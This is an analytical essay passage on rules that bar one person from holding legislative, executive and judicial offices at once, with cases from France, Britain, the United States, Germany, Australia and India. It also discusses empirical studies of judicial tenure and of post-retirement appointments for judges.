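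The Assemblée nationale's *Séance du jeudi 18 juillet 2024* (2024), the official record, lists the votes for the three leading candidates: Yaël Braun-Pivet from Macron's camp, André Chassaigne for the left and Sébastien Chenu for the far-right National Rally.

| Round | Braun-Pivet | Chassaigne | Chenu |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 124 | 200 | 142 |
| Second | 210 | 202 | 143 |
| Third | 220 | 207 | 141 |

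The first two rounds required an absolute majority, but in the third the candidate with the most votes won. Braun-Pivet won by 13 votes. *Amendement N° CL23* (Léaument, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026) says that 17 resigning ministers voted and that she won because of them. Deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise, which had supported Chassaigne, wrote the amendment.

If 13 of the ministers voted for Braun-Pivet and none for Chassaigne, their votes decided the election. Without them the two candidates would have tied on 207, and Chassaigne would have won because he was older, which is how the Assembly's rules break a tie. The ballot was secret, so nobody can confirm how the ministers voted, but few of them are likely to have opposed their own camp's candidate.

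Replacing the ministers with their substitutes would probably not have changed the result, because a substitute runs on the same ticket as the deputy and usually supports the same party. The objection to the vote is therefore only partly about the balance between parties, and also about members of the executive helping to choose who presides over the house that is supposed to supervise them.

Ministers had done this before. In 1967, according to Prélot, ministers who had won seats resigned from the government on 1 April and voted for the Assembly's president on 3 April, and most became ministers again on 6 and 7 April. Their substitutes took over the seats a month later. In 1988, according to Revue Politique, ministers in Michel Rocard's government took part in electing Laurent Fabius as the Assembly's president.

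The challengers in 2024 could not get a court to decide whether the ministers had been entitled to vote. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews legislation and national elections, held on 31 July that no provision gave it power over the election of the Assembly's president, as it had held in 1986. Marine Le Pen, who led the National Rally's deputies, then went to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which rejected her case on 18 October. The court's *La contestation de l'élection du président de l'Assemblée nationale* (2024) explains that deputies exercise national sovereignty when they choose their president. The court held that the separation of powers between institutions prevented it from intervening, even if no other court could, so it did not rule on whether the separation of persons had been breached.

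Two associations and a parliamentary group asked the Conseil d'État to annul a decree on cyberdefence data that Attal had signed on 19 July, the day after the vote. They argued that by voting as a deputy he had chosen his seat and lost his powers as prime minister. The court disagreed. According to its *La règle d'incompatibilité entre le mandat de député et les fonctions* (2024), someone who holds both positions is replaced as a deputy but keeps his powers as a minister.

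That ruling settles what happens after a breach, which many incompatibility rules leave open. It also keeps a minister's decisions valid, which protects people who rely on them. But it gives outsiders little reason to sue. A person affected by a decree cannot use Article 23 to challenge it, and no court will review the internal election in which the minister voted. Enforcement depends on the Assembly, whose majority may include the members who benefit from the overlap.

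Léaument and his colleagues tried to change the Assembly's rules so that deputies who accepted government posts could not vote for its president. Their amendment of 3 July 2026 failed.

### Deputies who were also mayors

Article 23 did not stop a minister or a deputy from also running a town. Many French politicians combined national and local office, and the law set no general limit until 1985, when it restricted legislators to one other major office. An organic law of 14 February 2014 banned deputies and senators from holding local executive posts such as mayor. For deputies, the ban applied from the 2017 election. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Ancrage territorial des parlementaires*, the 2014 law also settled which office a person keeps and how the vacancy is filled.

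Critics of letting members of parliament also hold local office worried that a mayor, for example, would have less time for committees and might put his town first. Defenders replied that a mayor knows from experience how national laws work locally. Patronage was not the main issue, because voters and local councils fill local posts, not the national government.

Deputies who are mayors may differ from other deputies in age, ambition or the safety of their seats, so attendance records alone cannot show whether the second job causes a gap in parliamentary activity. It would be better to follow the same deputies before and after they became mayors, or to compare candidates who narrowly won a town hall with those who narrowly lost. The ban itself is hard to use as a test because it began with the 2017 election, which replaced about three quarters of the Assembly and brought a new party to power.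 Any change in activity after that could have come from the newcomers.

The ban did not cover ministers. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed extending it to them, noting that only an unevenly observed custom discouraged a minister from serving as a mayor. If lack of time is a good reason to stop a deputy from running a town, it is a better reason to stop a minister, who already has a department to run.

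### The Dutch exception for resigning ministers

The Netherlands and Norway also have such a ban, although Prélot thought in 1967 that the Netherlands was the only other parliamentary democracy with one. In Norway, an alternate takes a minister's seat until the minister leaves the government. In the Netherlands, the next available candidate on the party's list fills the seat. The government does not normally lose a vote, but a former minister has to wait for another vacancy or the next election to return to parliament.

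| Country | Can a minister vote in the lower house? | Who takes the seat? | Can the minister return to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, up to 95 ministers | The minister keeps it | Not applicable |
| France | No | A substitute elected with the deputy | Yes, a month after leaving the government |
| Netherlands | No, unless the minister has offered to resign | The next candidate on the party's list | Only through a new vacancy or election |
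| United States | No | The winner of a special election | Only by winning it again |

The Dutch constitution addresses the problem that France faced in 2024. Article 57 lets a minister who has offered to resign also sit in parliament until a decision is made on the resignation. Outgoing ministers often win seats in the election, and the next coalition can take months to form. Without the exception, they would have to give up either the new seat or the caretaker ministry before they knew whether they would be in the next government.

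The drawback is that the overlap can last a long time. After the election of March 2021, Mark Rutte spent months as both caretaker prime minister and leader of his party's group in the lower house, so he directed the largest party in the house he answered to as prime minister.

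## Bans on judges holding political office

Britain lets ministers sit in Parliament and France does not, but both bar senior judges from their parliaments. A government that wants a favourable ruling can threaten to dismiss a judge, give him a second post while he is on the bench, or let him hope for one when he retires. Secure tenure removes the threat of dismissal. An incompatibility rule stops him from taking a second post unless he resigns from the bench. A cooling-off period, or a permanent ban on later office, weakens the hope of a reward.

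A country can adopt any of these protections without the others. English judges had secure tenure for almost three centuries before Parliament stopped them from sitting in the House of Lords. Judges of India's Supreme Court also have secure tenure, but they can accept government posts as soon as they retire.

### The tenure clause in the Act of Settlement

For most of the seventeenth century, English judges served "during pleasure", so the king could dismiss them whenever he liked. According to *The Value of Judicial Independence* (Klerman and Mahoney, 2003), James II removed twelve judges in four years, mainly because they would not accept that he could suspend the law in particular cases. William III let his judges serve during good behaviour, but he kept the right to go back to the old terms. Bills to make the new terms permanent failed in 1692 because William and his allies opposed them.

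The *Act of Settlement*, which also contained the abortive ban on placemen, required judges' commissions to last as long as they behaved well (*quamdiu se bene gesserint*) and their salaries to be "ascertained and established". The two Houses of Parliament could still have a judge removed by sending the monarch a formal request, called an address, and the clause did not list the grounds for removal. The clause therefore protected judges from the king much better than from Parliament.

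The clause took effect only in 1714, with the new dynasty. Even then, a judge's commission ended when the monarch died, and the next monarch could decide whom to keep. Anne had dropped several of William's judges in 1702, and George I dropped several of hers. Parliament ended this rule in 1761, at George III's request. *Judicial Tenure and the Slowing of Legal Development in England, 1600-1800* (Murrell, 2017) notes that the clause never covered the Lord Chancellor, the head of the legal system, whom the monarch could always dismiss at will.

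The clause also did not stop a judge from taking political office. In 1806 Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice of the King's Bench, joined the cabinet. If he displeased the prime minister, he could lose his place there, though not his judgeship. Critics in Parliament objected that he might help decide to prosecute someone for sedition and then preside at the trial. His defenders cited Lord Mansfield, who had sat in the cabinet about fifty years earlier while holding the same judgeship. The government won the argument in Parliament, but no later Chief Justice has followed Ellenborough's example.

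### How share prices responded

Investors had reason to care whether the king could dismiss judges. The largest companies had lent heavily to the government, and Charles II had stopped repaying some of his debts in 1672. A judge who was safe from dismissal could more easily rule against the Crown, or against a litigant with friends at court.

Klerman and Mahoney used a daily list of London prices to build an index of the Royal African Company, the Bank of England and the two East India companies that then existed. They took the average daily change over the 100 days before an event as normal, then measured how far price changes departed from that average over three days around the event. For later events they used whichever of the big companies had enough recorded trades.

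| Date | News | Change in share prices beyond normal |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 1701 | The Commons drafts the tenure clause | +9.05% |
| 10 May 1701 | The king's allies try to delete it | −8.65% |
| 14 March 1759 | Parliament considers higher judicial salaries | +0.74% |
| 3 March 1761 | George III asks for tenure to outlast the monarch | +0.83% |
| 8 March 1779 | Parliament considers higher judicial salaries | +1.34% |
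| 12 June 1799 | Parliament considers higher judicial salaries | +0.33% |

The two changes in 1701 are statistically significant. (The draft gives the fall in May as 9.24 per cent in its text and 8.65 per cent in its table.) The four later changes are not individually significant, but all were positive, and in each case the average daily return was above the median for the preceding period. If the news had made no difference, the chance of all four averages being above the median would be one in sixteen.

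The tenure clause would not apply until Anne died, which happened thirteen years later. At the interest rate of the time, 5 per cent, a pound due in thirteen years was worth about 53 pence. Klerman and Mahoney therefore suggest that, if investors had guessed Anne's lifespan correctly, they would have valued immediate security of tenure at about 17 per cent of the price of their shares. That is a large effect, given that the clause mostly confirmed what William was already doing.

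For three of the later events, London can also be compared with Amsterdam, where investors traded the same English shares. News took about three days to cross the North Sea, so Amsterdam prices could be used to estimate what London prices would have been without the news from Parliament. London did better in all three cases, by 3.87 per cent in 1759, 4.01 per cent in 1761 and 7.79 per cent in 1779, but only the last difference was statistically significant. No such comparison exists for 1701, when it would have been most useful.

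The March result has a serious problem because the Commons also drafted other limits on future monarchs on 10 and 11 March, including the ban on placemen and a rule against fighting for foreign territories without Parliament's consent. Klerman and Mahoney argue that these limits would have pushed prices down, because they annoyed William and put the bill at risk, and with it the Protestant succession. That is plausible, but they could not measure it, and investors may have liked the ban on placemen.

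The May result is harder still to interpret. The motion to delete the clause failed. On the same day, the Commons changed the clause so that removing a judge would take both Houses instead of either one, which on its face made judges more secure. Klerman and Mahoney treat the day as bad news because it showed that the king's supporters were still fighting the clause, and because the Commons lost the power to remove the king's choices on its own. But the largest daily fall, 5.79 per cent, came on 9 May, the day before the vote. Rumours of the motion or something unrelated could explain this. Prices had been unusually unstable since 18 March, when Parliament began debating William's negotiations with France, so large movements were less unusual in May than in the winter months that the study used as its baseline. Klerman and Mahoney got similar results when they used the period from July 1701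 as the baseline instead, but that period was also calm.

In a later survey of the field, *Legal Infrastructure, Judicial Independence, and Economic Development*, Klerman (2007) puts the effect of secure tenure at about 10 per cent. He acknowledges that share prices reflect what investors expected and cannot show whether it happened.

To test what happened to the judges' work, Murrell collected nearly 400,000 citations from the printed reports of English cases and counted how often later courts cited decisions made between 1600 and 1800. He compared the three common-law courts, which the tenure clause covered, with the Lord Chancellor's court, Chancery, which it did not. After 1714, citations to the common-law courts fell by almost one standard deviation relative to Chancery. When he looked at the terms on which each judge served, secure tenure was associated with fewer citations for associate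 judges and made no clear difference for chief judges.

Murrell concludes that the Act of Settlement slowed the development of English law. His results do not contradict the case for secure tenure as a protection against the king, because citations measure how useful a decision was to later lawyers, and an impartial judge may write opinions that are rarely cited. The comparison with Chancery is also valid only if nothing else increased citations to Chancery decisions. Lord Hardwicke, who ran the court from 1737 to 1756, did much to turn equity into a settled body of law, and a rise in citations to his decisions would look like a decline in the other courts.

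### American judges in executive posts

The US Constitution gives federal judges tenure during good behaviour and forbids Congress to cut their pay. The Incompatibility Clause bars them from serving in Congress, which is why Senator Lindsey Graham could not serve as a military appeals judge. Federal judges may, however, hold executive posts.

On 20 August 1787 Charles Pinckney proposed a wider ban, under which a judge of the Supreme Court could not hold any other federal or state office. The Convention referred the proposal to a committee and never adopted it. Calabresi and Larsen observe that English kings had used lucrative executive posts to influence judges as well as members of Parliament, so the drafters had a warning of the risk.

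Three early Chief Justices took on executive work within twelve years. In 1794 George Washington sent John Jay to negotiate a treaty with Britain. Some senators objected that a judge should not hold a second post at the president's pleasure, but the Senate confirmed Jay by 18 votes to 8. In 1799 John Adams made Oliver Ellsworth an envoy to France. Ellsworth sailed that November and never sat on the Court again. He resigned by letter from France the following October. In 1800 Pinckney, by then a senator, tried and failed to revive his ban.

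Adams filled the vacancy with his Secretary of State, John Marshall. According to the Heritage Foundation, he asked Marshall to carry on with "all the Duties of Secretary of State" until he could make other arrangements. Marshall held both offices for about a month, until Adams left the presidency on 4 March 1801.

That month led to a conflict of interest. In his last days as president, Adams appointed dozens of justices of the peace. Marshall, as Secretary of State, sealed their commissions, but his department failed to deliver some of them. William Marbury sued for his, and in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) Marshall wrote the Supreme Court's decision on a dispute that his department had helped cause. An incompatibility rule would have forced him to leave the State Department in February, before Adams signed Marbury's commission. By 1803 Marshall was only a judge, so the rule would no longer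 have applied to him, and only recusal would have kept him out of the case.

Since then, no justice has sat on the Court while running a department. James Byrnes resigned in 1942 to take charge of wartime economic policy. Justices have still taken temporary assignments, though. Five served on the commission that settled the disputed presidential election of 1876. Robert Jackson spent the Court's 1945–46 term prosecuting Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, leaving the other eight justices to decide cases. Earl Warren at first refused to lead the inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination, partly because he thought justices should not do such work, but Lyndon Johnson persuaded him.

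Calabresi and Larsen compare the custom against holding two offices to the old custom that presidents served no more than two terms. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because Franklin Roosevelt ended the two-term custom by running for a third term in 1940, and it took a constitutional amendment to restore the limit.

### Judges on the Sentencing Commission

In 1984 Congress set up the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. It had seven voting members, at least three of them federal judges. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent and could remove them for neglect of duty, malfeasance or other good cause. Judges had to follow the guidelines in most cases, so the judges on the commission were writing rules that bound all the others.

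John Mistretta, who faced sentencing for a cocaine offence, argued that Congress had delegated too much of its power and had broken the separation of powers by giving judges this work. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by eight votes to one.

Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion first noted that the Incompatibility Clause has no counterpart for judges, and that the Convention had considered one without adopting it. Jay, Ellsworth and Marshall had each held an executive post while chief justice, which showed that early presidents and senators had read the Constitution the same way. In Blackmun's words, the Constitution "does not forbid judges to wear two hats", as long as they do not wear both at once. A judge acted as an administrator while working on the Commission, and only as a judge when he returned to his courtroom.

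The Court asked whether a particular post would damage the judiciary's integrity, so its ruling did not approve every second job a judge might take. It found the question of public confidence troubling, but was satisfied in this case because sentencing was already judges' work and no judge had to serve against his will. The president's power over commissioners did not worry it much, because a judge removed from the Commission would keep his judgeship and salary.

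The majority relied on secure tenure to protect judges from the president. Tenure reduces a judge's fear of punishment, but it cannot stop a president from offering a reward. A judge who wanted a seat on the Commission, or a second term there, needed the president's favour while he was still deciding cases in which the government was a party.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, objecting less to mixing judges with administrators than to creating a body whose only function was to make law, which he called "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". The guidelines have been advisory since the Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005, but judges still sit on the Commission.

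### The Lord Chancellor and the Bailiff of Guernsey

Until the reforms of 2005, Britain's Lord Chancellor belonged to all three branches of government. He was a cabinet minister who ran the department responsible for the courts, and the prime minister could dismiss him at any time. He also presided over the House of Lords and headed the judiciary in England and Wales. He could sit as a judge in the country's highest court and had great influence over who else became a judge.

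Defenders of the Lord Chancellor's office said it gave judges a spokesman in the cabinet. A Lord Chancellor was usually an eminent lawyer at the end of his career, with little to gain from pleasing his colleagues. Critics answered that he was a party politician who could decide cases in which the government had an interest. Lord Chancellors chose not to sit in many of those cases, but each decided for himself which to avoid.

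A case from Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, made it harder to defend letting judges hold political office. Guernsey's Bailiff was its senior judge and also presided over its legislature, the States of Deliberation. In 1990 the Deputy Bailiff, Graham Dorey, presided when the States adopted a development plan. Richard McGonnell lived in a converted packing shed on land that the plan reserved for growing, and he wanted permission to use it as a house. When the authorities refused, he appealed to the Royal Court, which ruled against him in 1995. Dorey, by then Bailiff, presided over the appeal and was the only judge of the law, sitting with lay members who decided the facts.

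In *McGonnell v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that McGonnell had not had an impartial tribunal, despite the British government's argument that the Bailiff only kept order in the States and did not take sides. Dorey had presided when the States adopted the plan and then had to rule on a decision made under it. The court held that this gave McGonnell a legitimate reason to doubt Dorey's impartiality, even though nobody had shown that he was biased.

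The court did not forbid a person to be both a judge and the head of a legislature. It declined to apply any general theory of the separation of powers and looked only at the link between Dorey's two tasks. If a different judge had heard the appeal, there would have been no breach, even if Dorey had kept both offices. McGonnell's right therefore works more like recusal than like an incompatibility rule. A person may hold both offices but must step aside when both roles bear on the same case. A Lord Chancellor could have to do this often, because his government sponsored most new legislation.

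In June 2003 Tony Blair's government announced that it would abolish the office of Lord Chancellor. It could not do this without legislation, because hundreds of statutory provisions gave the Lord Chancellor duties that someone had to perform. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 instead divided up the office's roles. The Lord Chief Justice became head of the judiciary in England and Wales, and the House of Lords began to elect its own Speaker. The Lord Chancellor remained a minister but could no longer act as a judge. The Act also barred members of the House of Lords from sitting or voting there while they hold senior judicial office, and it created the Supreme Court, which opened in 2009.

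One drawback of the division is that Lord Chancellors can now be career politicians with no legal training, and some have been ambitious for promotion. In November 2016 the *Daily Mail* called three judges "enemies of the people" after they ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving the European Union. The Lord Chancellor, Liz Truss, took two days to issue a short statement supporting the judiciary's independence, and the Lord Chief Justice later criticised her publicly. An old-fashioned Lord Chancellor, himself a judge, might have defended them sooner, although he would also have been a member of the government that had just lost the case.

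### German and Australian rules for serving judges

Section 4 of the German Judiciary Act of 1961 sets a general rule that a judge may not carry out judicial tasks and legislative or executive tasks at the same time. It allows several kinds of extra work, including court administration, university teaching and research, examining, and other tasks that a statute assigns to courts or judges. Like the general clause in Virginia's constitution of 1776, the rule depends on the nature of the task rather than the title of the office. The list of exceptions settles many doubtful cases in advance, although the one for statutory tasks lets parliament create more exceptions.

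Under section 36 of the Act, a judge who accepts a seat in the Bundestag (the national parliament) or joins a government loses the right and the duty to act as a judge, without a court having to rule on it. The judge can apply to return to the judiciary after leaving parliament.

Jens Maier, a judge in Dresden, tested that arrangement. He sat in the Bundestag from 2017 to 2021 for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. When he lost his seat, he asked to return as a judge, and the state of Saxony had to give him a post. Saxony then asked a special court for judges to remove him, and in 2022 the court ordered his retirement on the ground that his political conduct had damaged trust in the judiciary. A federal court upheld the order in 2023. Section 4 had worked as intended, since Maier never held both offices at once, but the dispute was about whether the public could trust him as a judge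 after what he had said as a politician.

Australia's constitution has no such provision for federal judges, but its highest court inferred one from the chapter on the courts. In the 1990s, developers wanted to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, and a group of Ngarrindjeri women said it would harm a sacred area. The law required the federal minister to consider a report before deciding whether to protect the area, and he chose Jane Mathews, a judge of the Federal Court, to write it.

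In *Wilson v. Minister for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Affairs* (1996), the High Court held by six to one that Justice Mathews could not accept an appointment to advise a minister. Australian law lets judges take on some non-judicial tasks as private individuals, such as approving telephone taps, if the work is compatible with their judicial office. The majority held that if a task was closely connected with the work of the legislature or the executive, the judge had to be able to perform it without following either branch's instructions, advice or wishes, and had to exercise any discretion on legal rather than political grounds. Mathews would have been advising on a political decision, and nothing in the law guaranteed her independence from the minister.

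Justice Michael Kirby dissented, pointing to the many inquiries that Australian judges had led. The majority borrowed a warning from *Mistretta* that politicians may not use the judiciary's reputation "to cloak their work in the neutral colors of judicial action". Both courts accepted this principle, but the American court let judges stay on a Commission that wrote binding rules, while the Australian court barred Mathews from a role in which she would only have written a report. The best explanation is that the president could not instruct the Commission, whereas Mathews would in effect have been part of the minister's staff.

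| Rule | What a serving judge may not do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| US Incompatibility Clause | Sit in Congress | The clause does not specify |
| *McGonnell* | Judge a case about rules he helped to adopt | The hearing is unfair, but he keeps both offices |
| UK Constitutional Reform Act 2005 | Sit or vote in the House of Lords | He is disqualified until he leaves the bench |
| German Judiciary Act | Carry out legislative or executive tasks | A seat in parliament or government suspends his judicial work |
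| *Wilson* | Do executive work without independence from ministers | The extra appointment is invalid |

### Government posts after retirement

Every rule in the table applies to sitting judges. In India, much of the concern is about the jobs judges get after they leave the bench. Supreme Court judges must retire at 65, and governments often appoint them to tribunals, commissions and other public bodies. Aney, Dam and Ko (2021), in *Jobs for justice(s)*, asked whether the prospect of such a post affects how judges decide cases.

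They collected the Supreme Court's reported cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014 and recorded who won. A government may appoint people who already agree with it, so showing that judges who later received posts had often favoured the government would prove little. They therefore looked for a difference in incentives that the judges had not chosen.

The law requires the judges to retire at sixty-five, regardless of the electoral calendar. If a judge retires early in a government's term, the ministers whose case he is deciding will still be in office when he needs a job. If he retires just before an election, they may be gone before they can reward him. A judge also has more to offer in an important case. *Jobs for justice(s)* therefore measures how much temptation a judge faces by combining the importance of the case with whether he will retire with enough of the government's term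 left for it to reward him. The study treats cases as randomly allocated, so important ones should not go systematically to judges who need a job.

An important case and a well-timed retirement together made judges more likely to rule for the government. Differing political views could not easily explain this, since a judge's views do not depend on how close his birthday is to an election. Judges who wrote judgments in the government's favour were also more likely to get prestigious posts after retiring. This second finding is weaker evidence of a reward, because ministers might appoint a judge whose reasoning they admired.

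The study assumes that cases were allocated at random, but they may not have been. In January 2018 four of the Supreme Court's most senior judges complained at a press conference that the Chief Justice was giving important cases to selected colleagues. The events they described came after the study's period, but the Chief Justice had the same control over allocation before 2014. If he had used it to send important cases to judges who were both sympathetic to the government and about to retire at a convenient time, the results would overstate the effect of ambition. That is possible, though he would have had to allocate cases in a rather elaborate pattern.

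A ban on holding two offices at once does not address this problem, because the judge takes the second office only after leaving the first. Secure tenure that ends at 65 does not help either, and the retirement age may even strengthen the incentive. An Indian judge has to leave at an age when many lawyers are still working, while an American federal judge can stay on the bench for life and so has less need of another job.

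India's Constitution forbids retired Supreme Court judges to practise in any Indian court, which makes the government a more important employer for them. It does not forbid them to take public office. The drafters evidently knew how to write such a rule, because they imposed one on the Comptroller and Auditor-General, who audits the government's accounts.

The best-known recent example is Ranjan Gogoi, who retired as Chief Justice in November 2019. Four months later, the government nominated him to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. Article 14's *If Verdicts Favour Govt, Judges Can Get Top Jobs* quotes his earlier remark that some people regarded any post-retirement appointment as "a scar on judicial independence". Gogoi never sat in parliament and the Supreme Court at the same time, so an incompatibility rule would not have prevented his appointment. Abhijit Gangopadhyay, a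 judge in Calcutta, resigned in March 2024, joined the governing party within days and won a seat in the lower house that June.

A cooling-off period would weaken the incentive that Aney and colleagues measured, because a government might lose power before it could keep its promise. The effect would depend on the length of the wait. Indian governments have terms of up to five years, so with a two-year wait, a government could still reward a judge who retired in the first three years of a full term. It could reward a judge who retired later only if it won the next election.

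India's law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, has rejected the idea. TaxTMI reports that he thinks it is wrong to assume judges expect rewards for favourable rulings, and that a capable person should be able to start work quickly. He also complained that many posts on the country's 21 tribunals were vacant because retired judges preferred arbitration, which is private and usually better paid. The shortage is a real objection to a long wait, since these tribunals need people with judicial experience. But parliament could deal with it by letting an independent body choose the tribunal members, so that judges would not owe their new jobs to a party to their old cases. Some judges have ruled out such jobs for themselves, including Chief Justice B. R. Gavai, who said in 2025 that he would not accept any government post after retiring.

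The Maldives has considered a cooling-off rule for judges who resign or lose their posts. A government-backed bill would make them wait two years before appearing as lawyers in courts where they had served, according to Atoll Times' *Bill proposes 2-year ban on legal practice for resigned or removed judges*. On 7 July 2025, 69 members of parliament voted to send the bill to committee (Leah, 2025, *Judges Act amendment accepted by parliament, referred to committee*).

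This would stop a former judge from using his friendships with the judges who hear his clients' cases. It addresses a different danger from the one in India, because its waiting period applies to legal practice, not government posts. It could also add to a government's power over judges where tenure is weak. In May 2025, two months before the vote, the Maldivian parliament dismissed two Supreme Court judges. Under the bill, a judge dismissed this way would also lose some of his work as a lawyer.

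## What separate persons protect that separate functions do not

Britain lets ministers keep their seats in Parliament, and the United States lets judges take executive posts. Both countries still keep lawmaking, administration and judging largely apart, so an incompatibility rule needs a justification beyond separating those functions.

One way to find what separate persons protect is to imagine a constitution in which the legislature only makes laws and the departments only carry them out, but a senator may also run a department. Anything the country loses by letting her hold both offices is something that separating the functions did not protect.

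### Whether one person can keep the stages apart

Waldron gives the best reason to think that little would be lost if the same people performed separate functions. He values separated powers mainly because they make government act on people in stages. Legislators settle and publish a general rule, people have time to adjust, officials decide how to enforce it, and a court hears the accused before anyone punishes him. His example is Voltaire, who was beaten by a nobleman's servants while their master watched, and then was jailed in the Bastille for complaining. Waldron argues that even if Voltaire had deserved the beating, a statute, a hearing and a formal decision to carry out the sentence should have come first.

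This sequence does not require a different person at each stage. Waldron points to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who opposed any division of sovereign power. Hobbes's ruler still publishes laws before punishing anyone under them, and sets up courts to apply them. But Hobbes sometimes merged the stages, as when he argued that a sovereign is not bound by his own laws because he can repeal them whenever he likes.

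Waldron thinks separate people matter because they help keep the stages separate. A judge who cannot write laws has to wait for someone else to write them. The imaginary constitution might lose six other things even if its senator observed every stage perfectly.

### Freedom from a patron

The president can dismiss the senator as head of her department for any reason, including a vote he dislikes. If she wants to keep that job, she has to keep him content with her votes in the Senate, even if he never mentions them.

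The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), calls this sort of exposure domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and she has no control over how he uses that power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave has to live knowing that he could.

Pettit's account explains why placemen could be a problem even though it is hard to show that their posts changed their votes. A placeman who sincerely agreed with the government still depended on it, because it could dismiss him if he ever changed his mind. Sir Francis Winnington lost his post as solicitor-general this way.

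Pettit's account does not cover everything the reformers feared. He does not count a reward as interference, because it does not make anyone's options worse, so a president who merely tempts a senator with a post does not dominate her. An incompatibility rule has much the same limit. It stops the president from pressuring her through a post she already holds, but she can still hope to get one later.

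The hope of gaining a second office can itself do damage. Calabresi and Larsen consider what might happen if American state officials could also hold federal posts. Each official would have a reason to be more helpful to Washington than the others, and together they might give away important state interests. An official who refused to compete would only lose the post to someone else, but a general ban would stop all of them from competing.

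Recusal would hardly help the senator, because she would have to abstain from every vote the president cared about. Disclosure would inform voters about her post, but the president could still take it away. The safeguards that work reduce his discretion. A fixed term with protection against dismissal gives him less to threaten her with, although he may still decide whether to reappoint her. Calabresi and Larsen propose a neater solution for judges: a judge could take on an executive task only if every other federal judge had it on the same terms. Federal judges already naturalise new citizens and conduct weddings on that basis, and because they all have these tasks, a president cannot use them to win over any one judge.

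### A motive to resist the other branch

A legislature's power to refuse money or reject a bill is a check only if its members are willing to use it. Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* that the best security against one branch gradually absorbing the others was to give the people in each "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives to resist". He wrote that each department "should have a will of its own", and that its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He also wanted their pay to depend as little as possible on the other branches.

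The senator who also heads a department has the means to resist but much less motive. If the Senate gives up a power to her department, she gains as its head what she loses as a senator. She may even prefer the change, since she shares the Senate's powers with all the other senators.

Franklin Roosevelt met this kind of resistance in 1937, when he asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down parts of his programme. His party held more than three quarters of the Senate, but in July the Senate killed the bill by voting 70 to 20 to send it back to committee. The senators who defeated him had no posts in his administration to lose. Joseph Robinson, the majority leader, whom many people expected Roosevelt to appoint to the Court, fought for the bill until he died that month. The episode is only suggestive, because some senators opposed Roosevelt's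 other policies too, and they were defending the Court's independence more than the Senate's.

A veto cannot replace the motive to defend one's branch, because it is only one of the means of doing so. Recusal would make matters worse, because it would remove a senator who also held executive office from the votes in which the Senate most needed defenders.

Holding two offices can also create a motive to resist. The Convention of 1787 considered barring members of Congress from state office but dropped the idea. According to Calabresi and Larsen, Luther Martin of Maryland defended the decision because a state post would bind a member "more closely to his State". James Wilson opposed it because he feared that such members would depend too much on the states. Both men expected the same effect, but only Martin wanted it. A senator who also held state office would be better at defending the states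 against Congress and worse at defending Congress against the states.

### Party loyalty and loyalty to an institution

Madison assumed that officials care about the power of their own branch. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), argue that they care much more about their party. Congress resists a president from the other party and helps one from its own, so how much the branches check each other depends largely on who won the last elections.

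In *The False Allure of the Anti-Accumulation Principle*, Herz and Stack accept this account. They write that the check largely disappears when one party controls both branches, and becomes a nearly complete barrier when different parties control them, so that the president has to choose between paralysis and overreaching. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) describes "situational constitutionalists" in Congress, whose principles depend on which party has the presidency, as a sign that the separation of powers has broken down.

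Parties can also separate branches of government that a constitution joins. In the abstract of an article posted on Election Law Blog, Stephen Gardbaum argues that party and electoral systems affect how concentrated power is in both presidential and parliamentary countries. For example, a prime minister without a majority has to bargain with parliament even though the ministers sit in it.

If Levinson and Pildes are right, letting the senator run a department would often do little to reduce the Senate's independence, because if she belonged to the president's party, she would usually support him anyway.

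David Fontana and Aziz Huq reply that institutions can generate loyalty of their own. They mean an official's tendency to act on what she takes to be her institution's best interests, whether she sincerely identifies with it or merely wants a career there. Rules on who can enter and leave an institution, a clear mandate, and the networks of people its members work with all affect how loyal those members are likely to be.

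One of their examples is John Ashcroft, who as attorney general resisted White House pressure to authorise a surveillance programme that he and his deputy, James Comey, thought went beyond the law. Party loyalty does not explain his resistance, because he and President George W. Bush were both Republicans. Bruff cited Ashcroft to show that a senator who joins the executive soon stops being loyal to Congress. But Ashcroft's willingness to resist the president suggests that his new loyalty was at least partly to the Justice Department and its view of the law.

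Fontana and Huq claim only that this kind of loyalty sometimes matters, and they think it is stronger in the executive and the courts than in Congress. Their main example for Congress is the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which cut the number of committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, and strengthened their supervision of the executive. They concede that having to go back seventy years for an example is telling. The weaker loyalty in Congress is also awkward for defenders of the Incompatibility Clause, because Congress is the branch whose members the drafters most wanted to keep independent.

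The party objection therefore greatly weakens the argument from motive but does not defeat it. An incompatibility rule can make it less risky for a senator to put the Senate before her party, because she has no department to lose, though it cannot make her do so. This matters most when the governing party is split.

### Impartiality towards one's own earlier acts

People tend to defend decisions they have made. They may want to protect their reputations or still believe the arguments that first persuaded them. If the same official later reviews the decision while holding a different office, the person who complained about it gets little real review.

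In the seventeenth century, John Locke made a related argument about legislation. As Waldron explains it, legislators who have to live under their own laws have a reason not to make them oppressive. If they can also enforce the laws, they lose that reason because they can exempt themselves. Waldron notes that even separate enforcers might spare the lawmakers if both groups belonged to the same party.

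As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as Pennsylvania's chief justice, he refused to withdraw from a case about that sentence and joined the other justices in reinstating it. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Castille's participation had denied Williams due process, whether or not his vote had affected the result.

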